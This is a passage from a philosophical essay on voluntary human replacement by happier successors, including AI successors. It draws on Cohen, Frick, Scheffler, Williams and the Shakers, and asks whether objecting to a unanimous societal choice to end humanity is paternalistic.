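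Handfield points out that the interests of individuals are not as evenly balanced as the argument suggests. Postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been the last generation. It doesn't make the new last generation worse off, because without the postponement they would never have existed. Every generation that faces extinction therefore has a reason to put it off. But a generation has this reason only if it wants its projects to continue, and in voluntary replacement the last generation has decided that its projects should end or that somebody else should continue them.

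### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was a lifelong socialist, but he defended a conservatism about valuable things. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that when something valuable exists, people have reason to keep that very thing, and not just to preserve the amount of value it contains. Suppose a museum could scrape the paint off a fine old picture and give the canvas to an artist who would paint a slightly better one. If only the amount of value mattered, the museum should do it. Cohen would say that this treats the picture as a mere container for value, when the picture itself deserves protection.

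Cohen distinguished this attitude from a more private one. He had used the same eraser for 46 years and would have hated to lose it, even in exchange for an exact copy. The eraser mattered because of his own history with it, whereas anybody has reason to value a fine picture. This distinction matters when people no longer want to continue. If Cohen had stopped caring about his eraser, he would have lost nothing by throwing it away, but a picture doesn't become worse because its owner is tired of it. If humanity is like the picture, replacing it is a loss even if everyone has agreed, and the people who agreed have overlooked a reason that applied to them.

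On Cohen's view, better successors don't remove the loss either, because people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a better one. He saw this as a bias in favour of existing things that a large enough improvement can outweigh. So his view cannot rule out replacement in every case, and its objection is weakest when the successors' lives are vastly better.

The bias also has the odd consequence that a society that begins worse off can end up with a happier population than one that begins better off. Suppose people should give way only to successors whose lives are at least 25% better than their own. A society whose members have 100 units of welfare each should then give way to successors with 144 units each, but a society whose members have 120 should not, because 144 is only 20% better. If the successors had existed first and humans were the proposed replacement,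 the bias would favor keeping the successors.

Cohen's defenders can say that this is what attachment to actual things is. A man who loves his wife does not reconsider the marriage whenever he meets someone slightly kinder. This describes love well, and it explains why a society might decline to be replaced. It is less persuasive as a criticism of a society that agrees, because the critic has to say that its members should feel an attachment they have lost.

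Any existing thing that childlessness would destroy must be something that lasts from one generation to the next, such as a language, a religion or the species itself. Unlike consented death, childlessness does not destroy particular people, and the children who would have followed do not exist, so nobody could preserve them.

Mogensen groups Cohen with Johann Frick, for whom this lasting thing is humanity itself. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, as a natural wonder or a great work of art might, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. This doesn't require people to create as many happy lives as they can, just as someone who loves tigers need not want as many tigers as possible.

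Humanity could keep its final value even if its members no longer wanted it to continue, since that value doesn't consist in anyone's wanting it. But humanity, unlike a canyon, can't be preserved by leaving it alone, because someone has to become pregnant, give birth and bring up the children. Frick's view can therefore imply that a society has a reason to continue without showing that its members owe it to anyone to do so.

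Whether successors would preserve this value depends on where it comes from. Frick mentions capacities such as rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons and the ability to make and appreciate art. Successors could have all of these to a higher degree. If those capacities are what make humanity valuable, successors would have the same kind of value, and an objector would have to go back to Cohen's claim that the original is worth keeping even if something equally good would replace it.

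One of Frick's own examples also makes biological descent look less important. He imagines humans who continue as separate generations, each starting from scratch, unaware that the previous one existed. He says the species would survive, but much of what people mean by "humanity" would not. Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that humanity in this sense seems almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. A corporation can replace all its staff, so successors who read human books and argued about human history might continue more of what Frick cares about than biological humans who had forgotten everything.

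In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) rejects views like Frick's. He argues that any value they recognize besides the welfare of future lives will sometimes conflict with that welfare, and that they have no plausible way to settle the conflict. Voluntary replacement is about as direct an example as there could be. Always putting humanity's own value first makes a small and miserable human population preferable to any number of flourishing successors, while always putting welfare first means that humanity's own value makes no difference to the choice. A position between these extremes needs a rate of exchange between the two values, and nobody has proposed a convincing one.

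Fanciullo concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. On that view, we have no impersonal reason to prefer humans to happier successors. But adding up welfare seems to leave something out. Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia could contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia, yet only the loss of the utopia seems terrible. Uncertainty about how to weigh other values against welfare is common. People weigh historic buildings against new housing without a formula, and few conclude that the buildings have no value of their own.

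### What depends on those who come later

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal span but that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after they do. He then took a gentler case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thought most people would be appalled in both cases and would lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher might see little point in looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away, and people might care less even about music or friendship. He concluded that much of what we value depends on other people living after us.

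The infertile world closely resembles replacement by childlessness, except that nobody in it has chosen to be childless. The dismay Scheffler describes might not occur in a society that has decided to stop having children. Where it does occur, the loss falls on living people, whose work comes to seem pointless to them. The loss is therefore personal rather than impersonal, and the people who suffer it can waive any claim it gives them. Handfield thinks the frustrated projects of the last generation are the most powerful reason to prolong the species. If he is right, a society that unanimously agrees to be replaced has given up its strongest reason to continue.

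Scheffler also has an argument that doesn't rely on anyone's dismay. He thinks there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Members of the willing society presumably still value singing, jokes and family celebrations. If he is right, either they don't mind whether these things continue, which makes it doubtful how much they value them, or they expect their successors to continue them.

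If the successors will continue people's projects, most of Scheffler's worry disappears. A composer who wants an audience in a hundred years may not care whether it is human. But if the successors are happy because they have no interest in music, she will have no audience, and even if they love music, they may not want to listen to hers. If the successors cannot get cancer, they won't need the cure a cancer researcher is working on, and he may be glad of that.

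The dead also had projects, and nobody can ask them whether they agree to abandon those projects. Feinberg thought that some of a person's interests survive his death, so he could not dismiss the claims of the dead without argument. The German philosopher Günther Anders wrote that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had ever lived, since nobody would remember them. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that humanity's ending soon would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. The paper contrasts this idea with the complaint that extinction would waste an enormous opportunity to increase welfare.

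Successors can remember the dead and finish much of what they left undone. If people want a complete theory of the universe, for example, it hardly matters who completes it. But only human beings can fulfill the hope that humans will learn to live together in peace, and a society that hands over to more peaceful successors has given up on it. It is less clear that giving up would be a mistake, since people often abandon their grandparents' projects and few people think the grandparents had a right to insist on them.

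### Loyalty to human beings

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher and persistent critic of utilitarianism, took a different approach in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death. He thought the universe has no point of view from which humans could be important or unimportant. He also thought that people judge what matters from a human point of view because it's the only one they have, and that someone's being human is already a reason for other humans to help him.

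Williams imagined wise, benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running things. After studying us carefully, they conclude that the world would go better without us. A consistent utilitarian who accepts their reasoning ought to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask this person was "Which side are you on?"

The question is much harder to press when the humans have agreed. The aliens are imposing something on people who don't want it, and loyalty requires helping those people to resist. In a unanimous society nobody is resisting, so loyalty to the people suggests respecting their decision, while loyalty to humanity suggests pleading with them to change their minds. Williams would probably have thought that the willing utilitarians in Dai's variant had come to see themselves as the aliens see them, and that this was sad. His view gives a human observer grounds for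 saying so without claiming that the successors' world would be worse than ours, but it would not convince an observer who was not human.

Julian Savulescu criticised the essay in "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings" (2009). He argues that belonging to a species is no more morally important than belonging to a race, since a racist can also ask which side someone is on. In his view, a being's moral status depends on what it can do, such as act for reasons, so beings with greater capacities than ours could not have a lower status just because they were not human.

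Williams had expected the comparison. He replied that racists seldom offer "he's white" as a reason by itself and usually rely on false claims about other people's abilities, whereas people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason. This is not a strong reply, since a tribe that favoured its own members would be no better for doing so openly. A more promising defence is that loyalty doesn't require a low opinion of outsiders. Parents put their own children first without thinking that other children have a lower moral status.

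Savulescu's criticism is strongest once the successors exist. Humans who then treated them as equipment would be prejudiced. Before the successors exist, it is hard to see whom people would insult by preferring humans. A couple who have a child instead of building a machine have not discriminated against the machine they didn't build. So Savulescu gives people good reason to treat successors well, but not much reason to let themselves be replaced. It seems that a society could decline to be replaced without being prejudiced.

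The loss that Williams had in mind would remain unless people came to regard their successors as "us". People would probably see genetically altered grandchildren raised in human families that way, but probably not machines that arrived fully formed. Most possible successors fall somewhere between these.

### Successors who inherit everything but experience

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, describe artificial successors designed to preserve as much of human life as possible. They want these successors only as a last resort, in case a changing climate or an incurable virus leaves humanity with no hope. They don't propose replacing humanity to improve on it, and they think humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value.

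Lavazza and Vilaça imagine humanoid robots that learn from particular people, acquiring their memories, tastes and affections. Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a sick girl arranges for a robot to learn her daughter's mannerisms and attitudes, so that it can take her place if she dies. An algorithm would help choose which human traits to pass on, favouring sociable ones. The robots would probably not be conscious as humans are. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that the robots would preserve only part of the value of a world of conscious people, but think this part is worth having. The robots might act morally, even if their motives were not moral in the usual sense, and they might one day restart biological life.

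In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler questions how much value would be left if our successors were not conscious. He imagines someone who could live many more years in a state like sleepwalking, and in that time acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Erler thinks few people would want those years. He is equally doubtful about a world of unconscious systems that keep making progress in chess, science and the arts. He concludes that the case for artificial successors is much stronger if they are conscious.

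He seems to be right, and the example also counts against some accounts of what is lost. If the loss were unfinished science or unsung songs, unconscious robots could make up for it by finishing the science and singing the songs, but hardly anyone will feel that they have done so. Projects and traditions appear to matter mainly as part of the lives of beings who care about them.

By definition, the successors in voluntary replacement have better lives than ours, so on most views they must be conscious. But they could be conscious without having any continuity with humanity. Tännsjö's blissful robot, for example, might be extremely happy and have no idea that humans ever existed. Replacing people with such robots would increase welfare but lose nearly everything that Frick and Scheffler want to keep.

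Erler also mentions a "benign" extinction, in which the species disappears but its members survive by turning into something else. If that were possible, nobody would be replaced, and the only thing to regret would be the loss of the human form of life. Cohen could still regret that, but most other people would probably regret it much less than the loss of the individuals.

### The Shakers

No society has agreed to end the human species, but smaller groups have dwindled through their own choices. The Shakers are a Christian sect that began in England and moved to America in 1774 under their leader, Ann Lee. They held property in common, worshipped with ecstatic dancing and required every member to be celibate. They grew by making converts and taking in orphans, and had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century. Later, fewer people converted and other institutions took over the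 care of orphans. When Sister Frances Carr died in 2017, only two Shakers remained, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine.

The Shakers hoped for converts and did not intend to die out. When the society's leaders in New Hampshire closed the membership in the 1950s, the community at Sabbathday Lake kept accepting newcomers. Still, the Shakers kept their rule of celibacy even though they could see for over a century that their numbers were falling. Nobody forced celibacy on the adults who joined, and it is hard to think of anyone they wronged by it.

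Many people nevertheless find the Shakers' decline sad, which is some evidence that Feinberg was right to believe in free-floating evils. Yet almost nobody thinks that Maine should have made the Shakers marry. Together, these reactions suggest that an observer can regret how a community ends without wishing to overrule it.

Outsiders have carried on much of what the Shakers made. Museums look after their villages, collectors pay large sums for their furniture, and people who have never heard of the sect know the Shaker song "Simple Gifts", largely because Aaron Copland used it in *Appalachian Spring*. The Shakers did not always see this as survival. Sister Mildred Barker remarked that she almost expected to be remembered as a chair or a table. Admirers have kept the furniture, which was a by-product of a religious life. Successors who enjoyed human music and filled their museums with human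 paintings might likewise keep what we made without carrying on the way of life that produced it.

The Shakers could have saved their community by giving up celibacy. But the surviving group would have abandoned one of the things that made it Shaker, causing some of the loss it was trying to prevent. A society whose deepest shared conviction is that it should make way for others faces the same problem. If someone talks its members out of that conviction, humanity continues but their way of life ends. If someone compels them to continue while they still hold it, the surviving population lives against its own beliefs, which is not obviously what Frick or Scheffler wanted to preserve.

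The last Shakers knew that billions of other people would outlive them, so they never faced the situation Scheffler describes. Their example is better evidence about losing one way of life among many than about losing all of them.

### What people say about extinction

Parfit proposed a test for whether people see a further loss in extinction. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and asked whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, and that they would be wrong.

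Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants, assigned at random, read versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, or the text drew attention to the long-term future. In a "utopia" version, humanity would have a long and wonderful future unless everyone died.

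| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 50 of 213 (23%) | 27 of 144 (19%) |
| Zebras | 98 of 221 (44%) | 55 of 159 (35%) |
| Sterility | 97 of 208 (47%) | 44 of 153 (29%) |
| Killing, with a reminder of the long term | 97 of 193 (50%) | 58 of 147 (39%) |
| Killing, with utopia otherwise | 165 of 215 (77%) | 105 of 157 (67%) |

The sterility version is the closest to replacement through childlessness. In Britain, the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad was twice as large when it involved no killing. Schubert and colleagues say this is because killing draws people's attention to the immediate victims. The American difference was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), so the effect is less certain than it appears from the British figures alone.

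Even the British result doesn't show that people see an impersonal loss in childlessness. The catastrophe imposes sterility on people who may badly want children. Universal sterility would also leave no younger people to run the hospitals when everyone now alive is old, while 80% sterility would leave some. A participant who cared only about the people now alive could therefore reasonably call the step from 80% to 100% the worse one.

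The utopia version is just as hard to apply. It suggests that many people do count the loss of a very good future. But successors with better lives would have such a future, and the participants were not asked whether it had to be human. They also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, but successors might keep both.

Later surveys found similar views on whether extinction is bad at all. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each group, 66% to 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, and 21% to 27% said that it would be neither good nor bad. The Americans surveyed in 2022 also rated possible reasons why it would be bad, and the ones they rated strongest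 were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would breach a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer.

When Coleman and colleagues asked participants about their assumptions, most said they had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. On average, they still thought extinction without suffering was bad, though less bad. This is the best sign in these surveys that ordinary people recognise a further loss. It counts a little against theories on which a painless end is no loss, because a moral theory should account for widely shared judgements or show why they are mistaken. But neither team described an extinction that everyone had chosen, or told participants that happier beings would follow. To test views on voluntary replacement directly, a survey would have to do both, and vary whether the successors remembered us.

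## Whether objecting to a unanimous choice is paternalistic

An outsider who thinks the end of humanity would be a great loss might still hesitate to say so to a society that has chosen it. St Jules's second argument is a criticism of such outsiders, whom people often also call paternalistic.

### What paternalism requires

Gerald Dworkin wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, which divides the standard account into three conditions for one person to act paternalistically towards another:

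- What he does, or fails to do, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- He does it without that person's consent.
- He does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good.

Suppose three outsiders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, all think a society's plan to die early and make way for successors is a terrible mistake. Ada does nothing about it. Ben publishes essays against the plan and talks to any member who will listen. Cleo breaks into the clinics and destroys the drugs that people were going to take.

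Ada and Ben don't meet the interference condition, because Ada leaves everyone alone and Ben gives people something to think about but leaves the decision to them. Cleo does interfere, but she is paternalistic only if she does it for the members' own good. A reader of the thought experiment can't interfere with anyone, so he is in Ada's position, or in Ben's if he writes about it. On the standard account, then, nobody has been paternalistic just by objecting to voluntary replacement in print.

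Some cases are less clear. Suppose an outsider owns the only factory that can build the successors, and he refuses to sell to the society because he thinks its members would be better off alive. In a similar example from Dworkin, a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves her share to another child to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty or autonomy he has taken from her. The members likewise had no claim to the factory owner's machines, unless he had promised them to the society.

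Interference also doesn't have to involve force. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of it, and *Internal and External Paternalism* explicitly includes interfering with someone's decision-making in its definition. So Ben would be acting paternalistically if he told the members, for their own good, that the successors would suffer far more than he really believed, but not if he wrote honest essays.

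### Whether disagreement is an insult

Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because of the attitude behind it. On this view, the charge against Ada is more likely to succeed. Shiffrin (2000) argues that a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's because she thinks hers is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), emphasises the paternalist's negative judgement about someone's ability to advance his own interests. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016), builds on both views, arguing that paternalists deny other people's status as equals by taking over decisions that those people are able to make.

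On accounts like these, the factory owner may be paternalistic after all. If he refuses to sell because he thinks the members can't run their own lives, he is acting on a low opinion of them even though he takes nothing from them. But he might instead refuse because he doesn't want to help bring humanity to an end. That reason is about his own conduct and doesn't imply that the members are incompetent. Shiffrin's paper discusses a similar case at length, that of courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. She argues that such a court may be declining to help one party exploit the other, rather than protecting the weaker party from her own bad choice.

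The charge of paternalism is more serious when the people choosing are fully informed. An outsider who thinks they have made a mistake out of ignorance need not doubt their judgement. If they know all the relevant facts, he has to explain the mistake another way, and he may well conclude that they have reasoned badly or care about the wrong things.

Even so, neither Shiffrin's account nor Quong's applies to Ada. The members' judgement still determines what happens, so she has not substituted her own for it, and she does nothing to them because of her opinion. There is good reason not to extend these accounts to cover her. If it were wrong merely to believe that someone had judged badly, people would have a duty to avoid beliefs for which they had excellent evidence. When a man has repeatedly gambled away his money, his friends don't wrong him by believing he is bad with it, even if he dislikes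 their believing so.

Ada may not even have a low opinion of the members. She could believe that they reasoned well from a plausible premise that happens to be false. Two judges who hear the same case can reach opposite verdicts and still regard each other as fine judges. Similarly, people who reject total utilitarianism don't usually think that its very able defenders are unfit to manage their own affairs.

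### Arguing with people who have decided

Ben does try to influence the members, so he is easier to accuse of paternalism. But Cholbi argues that honest argument usually isn't paternalistic, because someone who sincerely offers reasons tries to engage the other person's judgement and gives her the chance to show that it is sound. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, goes further, holding that offering people reasons to change their minds on moral matters is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If so, Ben may be treating the members with more respect than Ada does, especially if she keeps quiet because she thinks such people can't be reasoned with.

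Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust and intrudes on decisions that are hers to make. Suppose a woman of sixty has planned her death for years. In her last week, Ben turns up at her door every morning with a new argument and tells her she obviously hasn't thought it through. His arguments might all be good, but he is still treating her considered decision as if she had made it in a panic. An essay she is free to ignore doesn't treat her this way.

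Philosophers who have replied to Tsai disagree about what Ben does wrong at the door. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts that giving reasons can be disrespectful, but holds that it is wrong when it goes against the person's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the woman has asked Ben to go away. Bondy (2024) thinks that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is a kind of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry for the good of her own understanding. That doesn't describe Ben very well if he is arguing for humanity's sake rather than to improve her thinking. The dispute is about how Ben should argue and when he should stop, and none of these philosophers needs to say that he should come to agree with her.

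If Ben deceived the members instead of arguing honestly, it would matter what he lied about. Cholbi distinguishes the powers to recognise options worth considering, to choose among them, and to carry out the choice. Ben could interfere with the first by preventing the members from ever learning that replacement is possible, with the second by exaggerating its drawbacks, or with the third by accepting their plan but tricking them into following a safer timetable than their own. Cholbi would regard the trick about the timetable as the least serious, because it leaves the members' aim in place, whereas the exaggeration is meant to change it.

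### Why the outsider objects

Cleo interferes without consent, so whether she is a paternalist on the standard account depends on her reason.

| Cleo's reason for stopping the plan | An example | What she is doing |
|---|---|---|
| The members' own good | They would lose decades of good life | Paternalism |
| Harm to others | Some of the people due to die are children | Preventing harm, which the harm principle may allow |
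| An impersonal loss | No one will carry on human traditions | Moralism |
| A mistake in the members' moral reasoning | They have accepted a bad argument for total utilitarianism | Depends on what she thinks is bad about the result |

Moralism is interfering with conduct because it is thought wrong or bad, even though it harms nobody who has not consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with dwarf tossing, a bar-room contest to throw a dwarf, who is paid and wears a helmet. A government is being paternalistic if it bans the contest because the dwarf might get hurt, and moralistic if it bans it just because treating a person that way is wrong.

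Moralism is easily confused with what Dworkin calls moral paternalism, which is interfering with someone to protect his character. Velleman thought that a person who trades himself away fails to respect his own value. If Cleo agreed, she might destroy the drugs to stop the members from corrupting themselves, which would be moral paternalism. Or she might do it simply because she thought the act wrong, which would be moralism. Dworkin admits that the two can be hard to separate, since someone who agrees with Plato that wrongdoing damages the soul will usually have both reasons.

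A mistake in reasoning isn't enough to justify stopping someone from acting on it. If a man gives his savings to a hospital because of an invalid argument, his bank shouldn't block the payment just because the argument is invalid. Anyone who wants to block it must think that something bad will follow, such as the man's poverty or a loss to his children, and whether the interference is paternalistic depends on that belief.

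Real objectors have several reasons at once, and Dworkin wonders whether it is too strict to require that a paternalist act *only* for the other person's good. We can test Cleo's main reason by asking whether she would still destroy the drugs if she became convinced that the members would gain nothing by living on. If she would, she was not doing it mainly for them.

She could still be accused of paternalism if she left the members alone and locked up their doctors instead. Dworkin points out that a ban on making cigarettes restricts the manufacturers, but its purpose is to protect smokers from a risk they have accepted. He calls this impure paternalism, because it restricts more people than it protects.

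Shiffrin's account would change one row of the table. She doubts that a paternalist has to be acting for the other person's good, and thinks it can be enough to take over a matter that is legitimately that person's to control. Suppose Cleo forced the members to have children for the sake of human traditions, because she thought she was a better judge of whether they should. On the standard account this is moralism, but on Shiffrin's it could also be paternalism. Her account seems right to treat this like forcing them to have children for their own good, since it is no more respectful. The account still doesn't cover Ada, because she doesn't take over anyone's decision.

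### Choosing for someone else's sake

People usually accuse a paternalist of thinking he knows another person's interests better than she does. That accusation doesn't fit the objector very well, because the members are giving way for their successors' sake, not their own. They may agree entirely with the objector that dying early is bad for them.

Lethal organ donation is a helpful comparison. *Consensual lethal organ harvesting* (McCarthy and Watt, 2023) begins with a healthy altruist who is struck by how many people his organs could save. Suppose he offers to die for five strangers and his sister begs him not to. He already accepts everything she says about his interests, but they disagree about how much one person should give up for others. He could be wrong about that even if he understands his own good perfectly.

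In *Should We Allow Organ Donation Euthanasia?*, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2012) discuss donors who have much less to lose, intensive care patients who will die anyway because doctors and families have decided to withdraw life support. Surgeons now wait for these patients to die before removing vital organs, and by then it is often too late to use them. Ruben Navarro, a 25-year-old in California whose mother had agreed to donation, died about eight hours after doctors removed his life support, and nobody could use any of his organs. Wilkinson and Savulescu propose letting such patients choose to have their organs removed under general anaesthetic, and the removal itself would kill them. One donor could help up to nine people.

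They argue that a policy that prevents willing patients from donating breaches their autonomy, just as taking organs from unwilling patients would. They also describe their proposal as a Pareto improvement on current practice, meaning it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The patient dies either way, and more of the people waiting for organs survive.

The point about autonomy also applies to voluntary replacement, but the claim about Pareto improvement doesn't apply when the members agree to die. They would otherwise have gone on living good lives, so they are more like the healthy altruist than the patients in intensive care. Choosing not to have children is closer to a Pareto improvement, since it leaves existing people no worse off if they don't mind being childless.

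The comparison also shows how someone could refuse to help without being paternalistic. Wilkinson and Savulescu's list of the principles that govern transplants separates the rule against harming donors from the rule against killing patients. A surgeon could turn the healthy altruist away because she believes that doctors must not kill, without claiming to know what is good for him.

Some defenders of lethal donation argue that neither the donor nor the surgeon needs to intend the death. If the altruist somehow survived without his heart and lungs, the five strangers would still have their transplants. This defence is much less convincing for consented death, because people die in order to make room for their replacements, and there would be no room if they survived. Someone could therefore accept the altruist's donation but object to consented death for reasons unrelated to the members'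 welfare.

Because the members are acting for others, they also can't so easily tell the outsider that the choice is none of his business. A man who gives away his coat can say that to his critics, but the members are deciding who will live in their world from now on, and it seems reasonable for other people to have opinions about that.

### Disagreeing and overruling

Whether or not Ada is paternalistic, it seems unfair of St Jules to complain that an objector wants his views to "trump" everyone else's. A woman who votes against a proposal in a referendum and loses may think that the majority has made a serious mistake and still accept the result. It would be strange to accuse her of wanting her view to trump the views of millions of other people, unless she tried to have the result annulled.

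St Jules could correctly reply that the referendum divided people, whereas Ada prefers an outcome that every member rejects. But if preferring such an outcome is objectionable, the complaint also applies to people on the other side.

Suppose instead that ten fully informed people unanimously refuse to be replaced. They and their children would have 1,600 units of welfare in total, whereas they and their successors would have 2,300 if the ten remained childless. Total utilitarianism implies that they act wrongly by refusing. A total utilitarian therefore disagrees with a fully informed consensus, just as Ada does. If her disagreement is objectionable, so is his, though he could reply in several ways.

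People who believe the theory still think the ten are acting wrongly, even though the theory itself has no wishes and so can't want to override anybody. In Ngo's thread, Knutsson pointed out that philosophers normally state utilitarianism as a theory about what is right for everyone, not just for utilitarians. Dai suggested that a person who calls utilitarianism right might mean only that it would describe his own preferences after enough reflection. Someone who means only that doesn't disagree with the ten. If Ada meant her own objection in the same way, she wouldn't disagree with the willing society either.

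The utilitarian might instead say that refusing to be replaced deprives the successors of good lives, while agreeing to it harms nobody. But he can't say this if he also holds that humans who are never born have no complaint, because successors who are never created would have no complaint either.

It would be more persuasive to say that people who refuse to give way are likely to be biased in their own favour, so their agreement should count for less, while people who vote for their own replacement aren't doing it out of selfishness. But they could still be wrong, and a utilitarian who argues this way accepts that outsiders may consider why people agree before deciding how much their agreement counts, which is what Ada and Ben are doing.

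Finally, he could say that he merely disagrees with the ten and would never force them. This is a good reply, and Ada gives it too, but it conflicts with his theory. Even if being forced to remain childless made the ten much less happy, the total could still be far above 1,600, and total utilitarianism would then make it right to force them if there were no better option. So someone who objects to outsiders overriding a unanimous society has a stronger complaint against total utilitarianism than against Ada, and can't consistently defend replacement with both that complaint and the theory.

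### How much an outsider's wish should count

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who is not the Dworkin of the encyclopedia entry, drew a distinction that helps in thinking about wishes like Ada's. Personal preferences are about what a person gets for himself, and external preferences are about what other people get. He thought a government that makes decisions by adding up preferences should leave out the external ones, because otherwise how well a person does depends partly on how much other people respect or like him. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers benefit from their neighbours' admiration as well as their own votes.

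H. L. A. Hart objected that the admirers' preferences are their own and are counted only once each, so leaving them out would fail to treat the admirers as equals. He seems to be right about the counting, but Ronald Dworkin's proposal to leave out external preferences is still attractive when those preferences are about how other people should live.

Suppose ten billion people each want, with a strength of 10, to give way to successors, and 200 billion people in a neighbouring civilisation each dislike the idea with a strength of 1. If every preference counts in proportion to its strength, the opposition outweighs the support by 200 billion to 100 billion, and the ten billion must carry on because strangers mildly dislike their choice. Hardly anyone would accept that. An outsider's mere wish for humanity to continue therefore seems to deserve little or no weight in deciding what the ten billion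 may do.

But the same rule would also exclude much of what the members want, because their wish for the successors to have the world is a wish about what others get. That leaves only their preferences about their own lives, and judging by those alone, many of them might prefer to live on. Their right to decide whether to have children and, more controversially, when to die is therefore a better reason for outsiders to leave them alone than the strength of their desire. Ronald Dworkin famously described rights as trumps over the general welfare, and on this view the members' rights would take precedence over it.

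People can give no weight to an outsider's wishes and still consider his reasons. If Ben has evidence that the successors won't be conscious, they need to check whether he is right, regardless of how strongly he feels about it.

### The case against using force

The charge of paternalism is much more plausible against Cleo. Gerald Dworkin notes that Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to interfere with a competent adult for her own good. Cholbi agrees that such interference is presumptively wrong, but thinks a large enough benefit might sometimes justify it, depending on how deeply the interference intrudes on the person's agency.

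Cleo would need a strong form of paternalism. Soft paternalists would let her stop people only to find out whether they are acting knowingly and voluntarily. In Mill's example, someone is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it was clear that he knew about the damage, and would then let him cross even if he meant to die. Cleo could likewise delay the deaths while somebody checked that the consent was real, but if it was, she would have to let the members go ahead.

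She also couldn't claim to be correcting a factual mistake, since the members know all the relevant facts. Gerald Dworkin contrasts a man who jumps out of a window because he expects to float with one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Many people who would stop the first man because he is mistaken don't think a mistake about values would give them the same right. If the members are mistaken, their mistake is about values, like the second man's, though they have a much better reason for their choice.

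The presumption against force is strongest for childlessness. The members would gain little from Cleo's interference, because they are going to live out their lives anyway, and she would have to do something like sabotage their contraception or compel them to have children. With consented death, she could give each of them decades more of good life, so the paternalistic case for interfering is much stronger. But destroying one supply of drugs would not be enough. She would have to keep watch, perhaps for the rest of their lives, over billions of people who wanted to die for a cause they believed in. Fox (2019) warns that paternalistic interventions often defeat themselves because they can undermine the status of the people they are meant to help, so the years Cleo saved might be much less good than she expected.

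None of this rules out preventing a death the person has not validly agreed to. If one of the people in the clinic is fifteen, or signed the form because his family threatened him, Cleo can take the drugs out of his hand without overruling a choice he was entitled to make.

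## Whether a fully informed consensus settles what is right

Ada, the outsider who thinks the society is making a terrible mistake but leaves it alone, might be respectful, but her judgment might still be wrong. If everyone concerned knows the relevant facts and agrees, it can seem that she couldn't be right. Whether she could be depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does.

### A theory and the people who accept it

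This question came up in richard_ngo's thread because of how Dai worded his variant. He first wrote that utilitarianism seems to imply that "humans who are utilitarians" should die to make way for the new beings. Knutsson replied that the theory applies to everyone. Dai thought this seemed to assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. He was unsure about realism, and his alternative reading of "utilitarianism is right" concerns only the speaker's own preferences in reflective equilibrium, when her principles and her judgements about particular cases are consistent with each other.

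Even on this reading, a whole society could be mistaken, because people can be wrong about where their own reflection would lead. For example, someone who converted to utilitarianism without ever hearing a good objection to it might abandon it after hearing one.

Ngo thought Dai's sentence contained a "type error", whether or not realism is true. He compared utilitarianism to the ZFC axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The axioms imply that 1 + 1 = 2, but not that people who accept them should believe it, because the axioms aren't about people's beliefs. In the same way, utilitarianism ranks acts or outcomes, and we need a separate theory of how to respond to the ranking. Ngo added that a utilitarian has personal preferences as well as moral ones, so it may not be rational for her to die just because her moral theory favours it.

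If Ngo is right, the society's unanimity doesn't affect what utilitarianism implies about replacement, which depends on the welfare calculation. The unanimity could matter only to whether anyone should accept utilitarianism, and Ada can agree about everything the theory implies and still reject it.

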